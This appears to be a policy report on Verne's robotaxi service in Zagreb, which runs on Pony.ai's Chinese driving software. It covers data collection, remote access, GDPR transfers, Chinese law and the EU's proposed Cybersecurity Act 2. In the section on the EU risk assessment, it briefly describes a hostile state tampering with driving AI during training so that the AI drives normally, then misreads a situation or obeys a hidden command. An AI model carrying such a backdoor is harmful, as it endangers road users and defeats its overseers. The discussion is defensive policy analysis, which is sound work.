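### One ride through Zagreb

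Suppose a passenger books a Verne car from the city centre to the airport, with a safety operator on board. Most of the steps below appear in Juurikas's account of Pejković's ride on 30 March.

The passenger chooses a destination in the app and pays €1.99, the introductory fare that The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) reported in May. The car arrives locked and the passenger opens it with the app, so Verne can link the passenger's account to a particular car, place and minute.

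On the way, the cameras capture pedestrians, cyclists, parked cars and the fronts of buildings. The software only needs to detect that a pedestrian is there and which way they are walking, but the image it works from may also show who they are. A screen in the back displays a simplified version of what the system detects. The passenger can also use it to adjust the air conditioning, call support or ask the car to pull over. Verne probably logs at least the support calls and the requests to pull over, since it may have to handle complaints about them.

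It is unclear whether the car films the passenger or records sound. Other robotaxi companies differ in how much they record. Avride's *Privacy Policy* allows it to record video and sound in the cabin whenever the vehicle's systems are active. According to *Cameras inside the car*, Waymo may use cabin cameras to find lost property and check that passengers follow the rules, but its microphones stay off unless someone calls support. Under its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, Tesla leaves the cabin camera and sound detection off until it needs them. Verne probably needs some view of the cabin in its driverless cars, because nobody else would notice if a passenger fainted.

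A small mistake on Pejković's ride is the best evidence of what data might reach Pony.ai. The car slowed to 40 km/h where it should have slowed only to 70, and the safety operator said "Reported". To fix such a fault, an engineer needs to know what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it. Pony.ai wrote the software, so it probably receives some record of the mistake. Its engineers could examine that record in Zagreb or Guangzhou.

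The car can't send everything it records. A typical modern car generates about 1,400 gigabytes an hour and quickly deletes most of it, according to an estimate cited by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2024). At that rate, a 14-hour day in Zagreb would produce 19,600 gigabytes. Even a generous constant mobile upload of 50 megabits a second would carry only about 315 gigabytes, or less than 2%. Staff could copy more at the depot, but the software, which Pony.ai writes, still has to select what to keep.

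This table shows who probably holds the data from such a ride:

| Data | Likely holder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and trip, booked through Verne | Verne | Inferred from how the app works |
| Account, payment and trip, booked through Uber | Uber, which must pass at least the trip details to Verne | Inferred |
| Video and lidar recordings of the street | The car at first, then unknown | The companies describe the sensors but not the storage |
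| Video and sound from the cabin | Unknown | Unknown whether they exist |
| Driving data after a crash or intervention | Verne, for 30 days | Required by the Croatian bill |
| Video from a triggered event recorder | Verne, for 90 days | Required by the Croatian bill |
| Technical records of faults | Pony.ai, perhaps also Verne | Inferred from the need to fix them |

Pony.ai and Verne did not mention data storage when they announced the driverless rides in September. But under EU law, the company responsible for personal data must tell people who receives their data, how long it will keep the data and whether it sends any outside the EU. A passenger can also ask for a copy of their data, which might fill in several of the unknowns in the table.

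A supplier may also have its own uses for the recordings. In Germany, MOIA and its partners share legal responsibility for the street video from certain test vehicles, and Mobileye also processes the video for its own purposes, according to MOIA's *Privacy Policy*. Verne and Pony.ai may have a similar arrangement, but they have not announced one.

### Collecting data about places and people

A government could spy through a robotaxi without controlling its driving. It would need only the recordings, which it could get from the car, a server or an employee with access.

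Data collection, hacking and the manufacturer's control are risks in all connected cars, not only robotaxis, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. If a car is Chinese, the Chinese government could also demand its data. Even a European car may contain a Chinese module that connects it to the mobile network, since Chinese firms accounted for 64% of global sales of these modules in 2022. The institute knew of no direct public evidence that the Chinese government had extracted data from them.

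A robotaxi records more detail than most private cars and passes the same places all day, but there are far more private cars. Verne started with nine robotaxis, while Western European buyers registered 95,533 new electric cars of Chinese brands in the first half of 2024, according to *Evaluating Data Security in Chinese Drones and Smart Vehicles* (Creemers and Lee, 2025). The Croatian authorities can also keep robotaxis away from a barracks by excluding the barracks from the permitted area, whereas private cars can drive past any building on a public road.

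Nobody has yet demonstrated systematic spying through Chinese cars, according to Industriemagazin's *Chinesische Autos* (November 2026). In one of the few detailed public tests, researchers in Norway logged more than 200,000 requests from a single Nio ES8, a Chinese electric SUV, over seven months. Almost 90% went to servers in China, but such evidence is hard to interpret.

Creemers and Lee report that most of the requests only checked whether the car had the latest map. They identified just one request of the kind that uploads data. They could not explain a file that the car kept downloading from Beijing or read some encrypted traffic to servers in Sweden. The test is evidence that the car was in frequent contact with China, but only weak evidence of what it sent there.

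### Interfering with a vehicle from a distance

A Norwegian test of two buses offers better evidence on remote access. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, compared a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong with a three-year-old one from VDL, a Dutch company. Ruter tested them inside a mountain at Sandvika (Bus-News), which shut out external signals (Fortune, 2025).

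Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over a mobile connection to update software and diagnose faults. ScandAsia reports that this access included the battery and power management systems, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus. Updating the VDL bus required a technician to connect to it physically. Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused its access. The testers also found flaws in the Chinese update platform, but a fix was already available when the results came out, according to Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*.

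Yutong replied that remote control of its buses was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the controls. Ruter's finding was about stopping a bus, not steering one, so the two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. They still differ on whether Yutong's access could affect the bus's ability to drive. Yutong's promise to ask for approval protects an operator only if the bus rejects unapproved updates.

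Ruter's comparison is better evidence of a risk in modern connected vehicles than of a difference between Chinese and European manufacturers. Ruter tested one bus of each make, and the European one was three years older. Newer European models, such as the Mercedes eIntouro, also receive updates remotely.

The critical systems on Ruter's bus are only loosely connected to the rest, so Ruter can isolate them and check updates before they take effect. This remedy would be harder to apply in Zagreb, because the software that needs updates in a robotaxi also drives the car. Verne could delay an update to inspect it, but it couldn't permanently cut the driving system off from updates.

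To interfere with a robotaxi, someone must be able to change its software or send it commands it will accept. The supplier may have this access legitimately, and a criminal or another government could try to steal it. Ordinary connected cars share the risk, but a person at the wheel can often still brake or steer, while a driverless car depends on its own safety systems. Stopping nine robotaxis would cause a local traffic jam, but stopping several hundred in one city at rush hour could hold up ambulances.

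### Losing the supplier

Pony.ai could also cause trouble without access to the cars. It might stop supplying updates and technical help if it went bankrupt, fell out with Verne or had to obey a government export ban.

The Zagreb cars might keep driving for a while, since they don't need the internet to steer. But their maps would go out of date, and newly discovered faults would stay unfixed. It is also unclear whether the software needs periodic permission from Pony.ai to keep running. Croatia would probably have to suspend driverless rides well before the cars stopped working, because nobody could vouch for their safety.

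The owner of an ordinary connected car would suffer much less. The navigation might get worse and the phone app might fail, but the owner could still drive to work. Manufacturers outside China can also keep control of machines they have sold. When Russian forces looted Ukrainian farm machinery early in the war, the American manufacturer John Deere disabled it remotely, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs.

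Ordinary product changes can also end support. In April 2026, Pony.ai presented a new onboard computer with a later generation of Nvidia chips (*Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*). Verne's cars have the older chips, so its contract would need to specify how long Pony.ai must support them.

### EU rules on sending data to China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the Zagreb service regardless of who owns the companies. The EDPB (2021), the board of European data protection authorities, regards most data from connected cars as personal, including technical data such as mileage and driving style, because it relates to the people in the car. Camera images may also relate to passers-by.

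A company may send personal data outside the EU only if the data remains properly protected. The European Commission has decided that some countries' laws protect data well enough, but China is not one of those countries. Companies therefore usually rely on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises protection close to the European level. Nio's privacy policy, for example, allows transfers to China on this basis.

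Such a contract cannot bind the Chinese government. Since a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, the sender must also check whether the law in the recipient's country would undermine the contract. If it would, the sender must add safeguards, such as encryption the recipient can't undo, or stop the transfer.

Opening a file in China that is stored in Europe also counts as a transfer. In 2025, the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. TikTok disputed the decision. Pony.ai and Verne would face the same legal question if engineers in Guangzhou could open the Zagreb recordings, even if every recording stayed on a server in Frankfurt.

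The GDPR doesn't restrict data that no longer relates to an identifiable person, so Pony.ai could send a detailed map of Zagreb's junctions to China without the regulation's checks. Such a map might well interest a foreign military.

### What Chinese law can require

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". In a report for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, Creemers and Lee consider it too simple to conclude, as many people in the European debate do, that a Chinese company could never refuse. The law has no clear penalty for declining to help, only for obstructing the intelligence services. Cooperation must also follow other laws, and Chinese companies have sometimes resisted handing over data.

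These legal limits are weak because no independent court can stop an intelligence service that insists. It is also unclear whether the "other laws" include foreign ones such as the GDPR. Creemers and Lee therefore give more weight to political consequences. Proof of spying would quickly shut Chinese carmakers out of rich markets, and the Chinese government has good reason to protect a company like BYD, which employs more than 700,000 people.

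This argument is less reassuring about Pony.ai, a much smaller company whose collapse would put few people in China out of work. But a scandal in Zagreb would probably also hurt BYD's European sales, and an intelligence service would have to consider that.

China's Data Security Law allows security agencies to demand data after "strict approval procedures". Creemers and Lee found it unclear whether this power covers data stored abroad. In April 2025, they rated the law's risk to Dutch data as low, but warned that the risk could change as China adds more detailed rules.

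A rule about software flaws may matter more for robotaxis. Since 2021, companies active in China have had to report exploitable flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, usually before they have a fix. The Ministry of State Security, China's spy agency, then receives relevant details, according to Atlantic Council research cited by Creemers and Lee. The Chinese state might therefore learn of a flaw in Pony.ai's system while the Zagreb cars still had it. The rule also covers European companies active in China, so buying a European car would not necessarily avoid the problem.

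### China's limits on its own driving data

China regards driving data as sensitive when foreigners might obtain it. Rules from 2021 require companies to store car data in China and pass a strict review before exporting it. The most protected categories include street video with faces or number plates and data on traffic around military sites. Creemers and Lee report that in April 2025 Tesla still couldn't export Chinese data to train its self-driving software. Officials had also barred its cars from some sensitive places, including the resort where China's leaders spend the summer.

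These rules don't cover recordings made in Zagreb, but they could affect what Europe learns about the cars' safety record, most of which comes from China. A Croatian investigator who wanted the original video of a crash in Guangzhou might have to wait for a Chinese export review, or never get it.

Chinese authorities also collect data from cars in China. Electric cars made since 2017, including those from European carmakers, send up to 61 indicators, such as location, to a national monitoring system. The connectivity standard that the industry ministry published on 2 July 2026 also requires remote management. Kong reports that the standard covers only newly approved models in China, so it does not apply to the cars already in Zagreb.

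The standard could still influence exports, because building every car with the same equipment may be cheaper. Creemers and Lee argued in 2025 that China's data rules encourage manufacturers to keep data inside the car, but the new standard gives them a reason to add connections. Added connections alone are not a sign of spying, since the remote operators Croatia requires also need a connection to the car.

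### What local hosting and local staff can solve

If Verne stored all recordings in the EU and only its own staff could unlock them, a Chinese agency could not get them by ordering Pony.ai to hand over a copy, and Croatian officials could inspect the servers. Croatian law already requires the remote operators who guide the cars to work in Croatia, so they are under Croatian jurisdiction.

These arrangements do not control what the software does, so a later update could make the car record more or send data to a different address. Delivering updates through a European server would not necessarily reveal such a change. Nio delivers its updates through Amazon's servers in Germany, and one of the Norwegian researchers told Creemers and Lee that Amazon was unlikely to be analysing the code.

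Official checks help but have gaps. Since July 2024, new cars registered in the EU have had to meet UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates, which include audits of how the manufacturer manages both. Chinese firms carry out a growing share of the assessments in partnership with European bodies such as Germany's TÜV SÜD. Creemers and Lee consider this a risk if those firms could come under political pressure. The Zagreb cars probably have national approval, so it is unclear whether they had to meet the full rules.

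Verne could reduce the risk further by having an independent laboratory test each update before installation. It could also limit which addresses the cars can send data to and log each time Pony.ai gains access. These measures should expose something as crude as a large unexplained upload, but a well-hidden function would be much harder to find. Long tests would also delay urgent security fixes.

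To protect itself against losing Pony.ai, Verne would need a different kind of agreement. It would need the right to keep using the software, a copy of the source code held by a third party, and engineers able to maintain the code. The engineers would be the hardest to arrange, since Verne chose to buy a driving system to avoid developing one.

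## The EU's risk assessment of connected cars and its proposed power to exclude suppliers

Verne can write safeguards into its contract with Pony.ai, but it is badly placed to judge whether the Chinese government might one day pressure the company. EU governments examined that question for connected cars in general in a joint risk assessment published on 13 February 2026, six weeks before the Zagreb deal. In January, the European Commission had proposed a law, the Cybersecurity Act 2, that would let the EU exclude suppliers over such risks.

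### Who wrote the assessment and how they ranked the risks

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) covers cars, vans, lorries and buses that exchange data with outside systems, drive themselves, or both. It deals mainly with deliberate attacks, not accidents. In the group, EU countries work on cybersecurity with the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The group takes its name and powers from NIS2, a directive that sets security duties for companies in critical sectors.

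National experts first listed what an attacker might do, then rated the impact and likelihood of each risk. They rated 14 of the 107 risks "critical" in impact and "medium" in likelihood. This was the highest combination they gave, so they considered none of the gravest attacks more than moderately likely. The ranking is based on the experts' collective judgement, not a count of incidents. Outsiders can't easily check it because the method is an internal document and the group did not publish scores for the other 93 risks.

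This table sorts the 14 top risks by area. The last column shows whether the group thinks the EU's vehicle approval rules deal with them, provided that companies and authorities apply the rules properly.

| Area | Top risks | Do approval rules address them? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software and its computers | 3 | Two of them, but not tampering by a hostile state during training |
| Engine, brakes, battery and other controls | 3 | Yes |
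| Communications | 1 | Yes |
| Sensors | 2 | Yes |
| Charging stations | 1 | No, but NIS2 covers their operators |
| Servers and software updates | 2 | Yes, unless the supplier itself is the attacker |
| High-risk suppliers | 2 | No |

Three of the four risks outside the approval rules involve a hostile foreign government, which might make a carmaker install hidden functions, make a major parts supplier do so, or tamper with driving software during its training. The last is closest to Pony.ai's business. The altered software could drive normally for years and then misread one particular situation, or respond to a command. The group knew of no attack on a car's onboard AI, but expected one would be hard to prove or trace.

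Ordinary hacking is much better documented. In 2015, researchers remotely took control of a car's steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2023, another team used a Bluetooth connection to get into the internal network of a Tesla Model 3. Excluding Chinese suppliers would not have prevented either attack, since both cars were American.

### The case against high-risk suppliers

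A supplier could attack a car without hacking it, by sending an update that the car accepts as genuine. Many manufacturers, including Nissan and Stellantis, already offer to disable stolen cars remotely. Carmakers have good reason not to abuse this power, because they would face lawsuits and lose sales. The NIS Cooperation Group argues that these deterrents are not enough if a government or army can coerce the company. It considers a large attack of this kind "not highly likely" but potentially devastating.

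There is good evidence of what suppliers can do, but little evidence of what governments have made them do. The group gives no example of a government forcing a carmaker to sabotage vehicles. The lack of past cases is only partly reassuring, because a government with this power might save it for a serious conflict. The group also says the Norwegian bus test found an undisclosed function for stopping a vehicle, which goes further than Ruter's own finding.

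The experts gave data collection by high-risk suppliers a lower impact score because it is already happening. This is an odd reason, since it bears on the likelihood of the risk rather than the harm it does. The experts warn that the lower score doesn't make the risk less real. For the Zagreb service, which has few cars, data collection is probably the more immediate concern.

The group does not call China or any company high-risk, and it mentions robotaxis only in passing. Its findings therefore support concern about a type of supplier that may include Pony.ai, but the group reaches no conclusion about Pony.ai itself.

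### Why UN Regulations 155 and 156 leave a gap

UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. The company has to identify threats, build in protection, monitor for attacks, plan its response and check its suppliers' security. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to be able to deliver software updates securely, keep track of them and return a car to a safe state if one fails. An authority reviews the company's update procedures at least every three years. The EU has made both regulations part of its vehicle approval rules.

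Both regulations rely on the manufacturer to defend the car. If a criminal alters an update in transit, its digital signature no longer matches and the car should reject it. But if a government forced a software company to add a function that stops every car at a set time, the update would carry a valid signature, and the company's records could show that it had followed every procedure. The manufacturer also checks the content of its own updates, so outsiders might never see the added function.

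The group also points out that governments designed vehicle approval to keep traffic safe, not to stop hostile states, and that the bodies applying the rules lack the resources for that task. The law firm Osborne Clarke reached the same view in *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products but exempts cars because Regulation 155 already covers them. The act does cover some components sold separately, possibly including software.

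The EU could enforce its existing rules before adding new powers. This makes sense for most of the 14 top risks, since by the group's own account approval rules address ten of them if applied properly. It also makes sense for charging. A study of 235 fast-charging systems in four European countries found that only 12% used a standard form of encryption, and excluding carmakers would not change that. But better enforcement would not stop a supplier from acting on government orders, because such a supplier could comply with the rules on paper.

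### Recommendations that bind nobody

The group recommends that the Commission and EU countries find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers. It gives priority to systems that make driving decisions, systems that connect the car to the outside, and systems that control the vehicle and accept remote updates. Pony.ai's driving system is clearly in the first category. The group also wants national governments to have the legal power to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, and wants companies to avoid relying on a single supplier.

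Another recommendation is for guidelines, "based on reciprocity", on where companies store sensitive data that isn't personal and so falls outside the GDPR, such as detailed maps. Reciprocity presumably means the EU would treat a country's companies as that country treats European ones. China already requires companies to store car data locally, so the guidelines could recommend that Chinese companies operating in Europe store such data there.

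None of this is binding, including the general guide to supply-chain security that came with the assessment, the ICT (information and communications technology) Supply Chain Security Toolbox. The toolbox helps governments and companies assess their suppliers, and the group will review progress after a year, according to the European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026). Verne therefore broke no rule by signing with Pony.ai six weeks after the assessment came out.

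Verne goes against the advice to use several suppliers, because Pony.ai provides the driving system for its whole service. Running two systems in Zagreb would make little sense with fewer than 30 cars, since Verne would have to test, map and maintain both. Verne could more easily choose another supplier for its next city.

### How the Cybersecurity Act 2 would work

The Act would turn part of this advice into law. As proposed on 20 January, it would let the Commission decide which suppliers are high-risk and which equipment is important enough to exclude them from. The Commission would have to make both decisions before it could ban anything.

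It could start by designating a country as a cybersecurity concern. Under the criteria set out in the Law Society of Ireland's *Warning on ‘sanctions-like’ EU cyber rules*, the Commission would consider whether the country:

- makes companies report software flaws to the authorities before they have a fix
- lacks democratic checks and ways to challenge the state in court
- hosts known attackers or refuses to cooperate against them.

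China would be an obvious candidate. Its 2021 rule on reporting flaws to the industry ministry matches the first criterion almost exactly.

The Commission would then list high-risk suppliers from that country, after consulting them and giving them a chance to defend themselves. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies the term to companies established in a designated country and to companies elsewhere that are controlled by its government or by one of its companies or nationals. The Commission could also list an individual company because of the risks it poses, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*.

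If the Commission designated China, BAIC BJEV would clearly meet this definition. Pony.ai is registered in the Cayman Islands but would probably meet it too, because its head office is in China. The definition would also cover Pony.ai through its founders if they are Chinese nationals. The Commission could therefore list both the software maker and the carmaker.

The Commission or at least three EU countries could call for a joint risk assessment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The assessment would identify "key ICT assets", the digital equipment and software that matter most in a critical sector. The Commission could then restrict high-risk suppliers' products in those assets or make companies remove them. Before doing so, it would have to study the economic effects, including whether the measure was feasible.

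Suppliers listed as high-risk would automatically lose access to EU funding, public contracts and the bodies that write technical standards, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the ban on public contracts more narrowly, as applying to those that involve key ICT assets.

The proposal is most specific about mobile networks, whose operators would have at most 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove high-risk components from key parts of their networks. *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, mentions compulsory removal only for these networks, although the wider framework covers 18 critical sectors. In the other sectors, later Commission decisions would determine whether components must be removed and by when.

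### Whether a robotaxi would be covered

It is unclear whether the Act could apply to the Zagreb service. Unlike the American ban on cars with Chinese driving software, the EU proposal applies to critical sectors, so the answer depends partly on whether Verne belongs to one.

According to VinciWorks' *Cybersecurity Act 2 and the Digital Networks Act*, the key assets would be those used by companies that NIS2 covers. The NIS Cooperation Group's overview of the NIS2 sectors relevant to connected cars lists vehicle manufacturing, intelligent road infrastructure, telecoms and electricity, but not taxi or robotaxi operators.

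The Commission could still argue that Verne is covered. NIS2 applies to operators of "intelligent transport systems", which EU law defines broadly as information technology in road transport, including in vehicles. A fleet of self-driving cars that takes bookings and relies on a control centre for help seems to fit that definition. Verne could reply that lawmakers meant systems that manage traffic for everyone, not one company's taxis.

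The driving system itself would be easier to bring under the proposed power. The group has already named decision-making systems among the most critical parts of a car, so the Commission would have an argument for treating them as key assets. The Commission would still have to decide to do so, and a system used by a few dozen taxis is a less urgent target than a mobile network.

European carmakers might be affected before Verne is, because vehicle manufacturing is definitely a NIS2 sector. Stellantis, which is to supply a van for Pony.ai's Luxembourg pilot, could face restrictions on the software it installs. But this is uncertain too, because a component in a car Stellantis sells may not count as something Stellantis uses.

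The Act as proposed would therefore give the Commission a procedure that might later lead to robotaxis being taken off the road, but it would not remove any on the day it came into force. Lawyers would probably argue over whether the procedure applied.

### National governments want to keep the decision

Most of the governments' objections concern who decides which suppliers to restrict, not whether the EU should restrict risky ones. The EU treaties leave national security to each country, but the Commission based its proposal on Article 114, which allows common rules for the EU's internal market. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether this was the right legal basis. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) of 22 May also records requests for a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers and a stronger role for national governments.

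Ministers repeated these concerns on 9 June, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Spain wanted countries to help define the risks, and Estonia wanted them involved in identifying problem countries. Finland welcomed the freedom to go further than the EU. Sweden was more supportive of common rules, because the EU's earlier voluntary toolbox for 5G networks had led countries to adopt different practices. The new toolbox is also voluntary, which is a reason to expect uneven use again.

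The Commission had already tried to answer the legal objection in its proposal, arguing that the Act would not stop any country from taking its own national security measures. It also argued that separate national rules divide the market and leave some countries more exposed, which affects their neighbours. This second argument is persuasive for mobile networks, which connect across borders, but less so for robotaxis in Zagreb, which would need another permission to operate in Slovenia. Still, the same software may run in several countries, so a malicious update could affect all of them at once.

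Industry's main objection was cost. In September, 17 telecom executives, including the heads of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, warned that replacing equipment could cost the sector up to €40 billion, according to *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Telecom companies have an interest in a high estimate, but they own a lot of Chinese equipment. Robotaxi operators own very little, so restricting driving systems would be far cheaper now than after years of growth.

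The Chinese government objects to the principle. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, told the Commission in April that "non-technical risk" was highly subjective and arbitrary. The criticism has some merit, since no laboratory test can measure how likely a company is to obey its government. Clear criteria and a right to challenge the decision would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### The Elisa Eesti case

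A court case from Estonia could help settle how far such decisions may go. Elisa Eesti, a telecom company, applied in 2022 to use Huawei equipment in its mobile networks. The Estonian authorities judged the equipment a risk to national security because of who made it. Elisa challenged the decision in a court in Tallinn, which referred questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave her opinion on 19 March 2026, a week before the Zagreb deal. In the *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), she proposed that EU countries may in principle exclude equipment because its manufacturer is a security risk, but not on general suspicion alone. She wrote that the authorities must assess how the operator would use the particular equipment, that their measures must be proportionate, and that a court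 must be able to review them.

Both sides of the Cybersecurity Act dispute can draw on the opinion. Jones Day stresses Ćapeta's view that the EU has no power to decide what a country needs for its own security, which supports the governments. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) notes that she also placed the Estonian rules within the scope of EU law. In her view, EU telecoms law has its own security aims, so national authorities can rely on EU risk assessments. A national government might try to use the February assessment in the same way to restrict robotaxis, but it would first need a law allowing this.

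The governments want more national control over EU decisions, which doesn't necessarily mean a softer line on China. Estonia, for example, kept Huawei out of a network and then argued in June for more national control.

The opinion is not binding. The Court's judgment was still pending in July, and there appears to have been none by early December.

### The negotiations in December 2026

By the end of November, EU governments had reportedly abandoned the power to designate countries. They feared that China would retaliate economically, Le Monde Informatique reported, citing Politico. The EU would instead judge individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Security assessments of each sector would still consider risks from non-EU countries, without singling any out.

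The change could matter less than it seems for a company like Huawei, which the EU has examined for years. The Commission could still consider the laws a supplier must obey in its home country, even if it never formally designated that country.

The change matters more for Pony.ai. Under the original plan, designating China could have covered every Chinese supplier at once. Under the new one, officials would have to make a case against Pony.ai specifically, and they would probably deal with much larger suppliers first. They could also ban one Chinese developer while another with the same legal obligations kept operating.

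The law is not final, and the European Parliament has an equal say with the governments in deciding it. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the Parliament, criticised the governments' retreat, arguing that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the retreat. In July, Jones Day thought a political agreement was possible before the end of the year, but the reports from late November and early December describe only the governments' change of position and mention no deal with Parliament.

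### What would change for Verne

If the Act passed as first proposed, very little would change for Verne initially. It could keep running its cars, taking passengers to the airport and receiving updates. Verne itself is a Croatian company, so it would not count as a high-risk supplier unless a company or national of a designated country controlled it.

Listing Pony.ai as a high-risk supplier would bring the first real restrictions. Verne would probably find it harder to use EU money for a service with Pony.ai's system, because the Commission also wants to exclude high-risk suppliers from the next EU budget. Verne says it paid for the Zagreb service privately, so this would affect its future plans more than its current fleet. A ban on public contracts could also matter if a city wanted to buy robotaxi services as part of its public transport, but it would not stop passengers from paying for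 rides themselves.

Only a further decision against driving systems could force Verne to stop using the cars. The 36-month limit applies to mobile networks, but it is a rough guide to what the Commission might consider reasonable. If the Commission listed Pony.ai in January 2028 and gave operators the same three years, cars that entered service in April 2026 would have to stop by January 2031, when they would be almost five years old. Many would be near the end of their working lives. Cars that Verne bought in 2027 for its driverless service would lose more of their value.

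The rules for updates during those three years would be just as important. A mobile operator can often keep an old antenna running while it installs a new one, but a robotaxi depends on regular updates. An immediate ban on software from Pony.ai would in practice end driverless rides long before the deadline.

At its current size, Verne could probably afford to replace its cars. At Pony.ai's target of $33,000 per car for materials, thirty cars would cost about $1 million. Even several times that amount would be small compared with the more than €150 million that private investors have put into the company. Finding another driving system would be harder, since even Pony.ai's finished product needed months of work before driverless rides could begin in Zagreb. If Verne had several hundred cars in several cities, the cost of replacing them would become a serious problem too.

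Verne might have to bear that cost alone. In Ćapeta's view, a security restriction on equipment limits how its owner can use it but doesn't take the property away, so the owner is entitled to compensation only if the burden is disproportionately heavy. Verne would have a better claim than a telecom company that had to replace some of its equipment, because Verne has no other service running. But a court might hold that a company that bought the cars after the February 2026 assessment knew the risk.

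Under the version the governments reportedly prefer, the Commission would have to examine Pony.ai itself. The important facts would include who approves updates and who can open the recordings, which the companies have not made clear. Verne would be in a stronger position if it could show that Pony.ai cannot change the cars or take data from them without Verne knowing.

Croatia might not have to wait for the EU to act. If the Court follows its Advocate General, a national government could exclude a supplier on security grounds after a specific assessment. Croatia's robotaxi rules do not provide for such an assessment of suppliers, so parliament would probably have to add it. The government would then have to decide whether to use it against one of the country's best-known technology projects.

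## How European politicians and analysts have responded

The city of Zagreb has proposed allowing fully automated vehicles on every public road in the city that is open to motor traffic. The proposal, which became public on 3 December 2026, would add one item and one article to the city's traffic rules and apply to all operators, not only Verne, according to tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026). It sets no limit on the number of cars and gives no date for the first paid driverless rides.

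According to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*, Verne needs this change before it can sell such rides, because the city can't approve the service until it sets rules for the cars.

The proposal also affects security, because the city would not use its power to keep robotaxis and their cameras away from barracks or ministries. The interior ministry could still insist on exceptions, because the 2024 bill requires its consent.

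### Reactions in Croatia

Antunović (2026) wrote in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* that the mayor, Tomislav Tomašević, is "preparing the city for Rimac's robotaxis". tportal also called them Rimac's in its headline. Both Croatian headlines present the service as a local project, although BAIC makes the cars and Pony.ai makes the software. In September, Popa put "on Chinese software" in the headline of an article for an international technology site, though the main obstacle in the article was the EU's approval limit.

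Croatian officials seem to have said little in public about the service's Chinese origin. Seven web searches in early December 2026, six of them in Croatian, found no official comment on it. The searches covered Chinese technology, data security, the mayor, the city's rules and taxi drivers, but not statements about Zagreb by the national government, the European Commission or members of the European Parliament. This evidence is weak, since an official could have raised the subject in a speech or deep in an interview.

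Much of the Croatian debate about Verne has been about money and whether the company will survive. It received €89.7 million in EU recovery funds for a two-seater that is not on the road. The Večernji.hr comment piece *Vijesti o Verneovoj smrti uglavnom su preuranjene i pretjerane* defends the company against reports that it is finished, noting that the head of Uber visited Rimac's campus and left impressed. Uber is an investor in Verne, so this is not independent evidence.

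*Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* (Simmonds, 2026) reported that about 90% of early passengers gave the service four or five stars. But the figure came from Verne, which then had about 300 active users, selected from people who had joined its waiting list early. They probably liked the idea of a robotaxi already. The selection also means that the service was less open in its first month than the word "commercial" suggests.

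A reporter from the news agency AFP took a ride at about the same time. The trip was mostly smooth, but the car stopped suddenly when an oncoming vehicle strayed into the wrong lane. The safety operator did not have to step in, according to AFP's report, published by the South African broadcaster eNCA. Verne's Filip Cindrić told AFP that there had been no reported collisions over tens of thousands of kilometres. That is too little driving to prove much about how safe the service is.

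The searches found no protest by Zagreb's taxi drivers either. Energetski portal's *Zagreb Streets Welcome Autonomous Taxis* raises the question of what will happen to their work. With about ten cars and 27 rides a day, Verne has taken very little of it so far. A large fleet could take much more, especially if Verne kept its introductory fare of €1.99.

Resistance is more visible in London, where black-cab drivers oppose robotaxis from Waymo and Wayve. A headline in *U Londonu je počeo rat protiv robotaksija* (Matanović, 2026) quotes a prediction that the cars will be stuck "until Christmas". Waymo is American and Wayve is British, so the drivers' objection doesn't depend on Chinese technology, and a ban on Pony.ai would not satisfy a driver who fears losing work to any robotaxi.

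### Reactions elsewhere in Europe

The trade publication newmobility.news gave a clear security warning about the Zagreb service in May. *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (2026) calls the service "a Chinese spin-off" and says that such technology always unsettles European officials, but names no official and describes no incident.

The article also cites industry insiders who believe the EU is paying "zero attention" to where robotaxi technology comes from. This was an exaggeration, since EU governments had published their risk assessment of connected cars three months earlier. But the insiders had a point about robotaxis, because the assessment mentions them only in passing.

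Clément Beaune, France's planning commissioner, criticised the EU for "lagging behind" on robotaxis, according to AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*. France had no trials scheduled. AFP lists European projects by Pony.ai, Baidu, WeRide and Momenta without raising any security concern.

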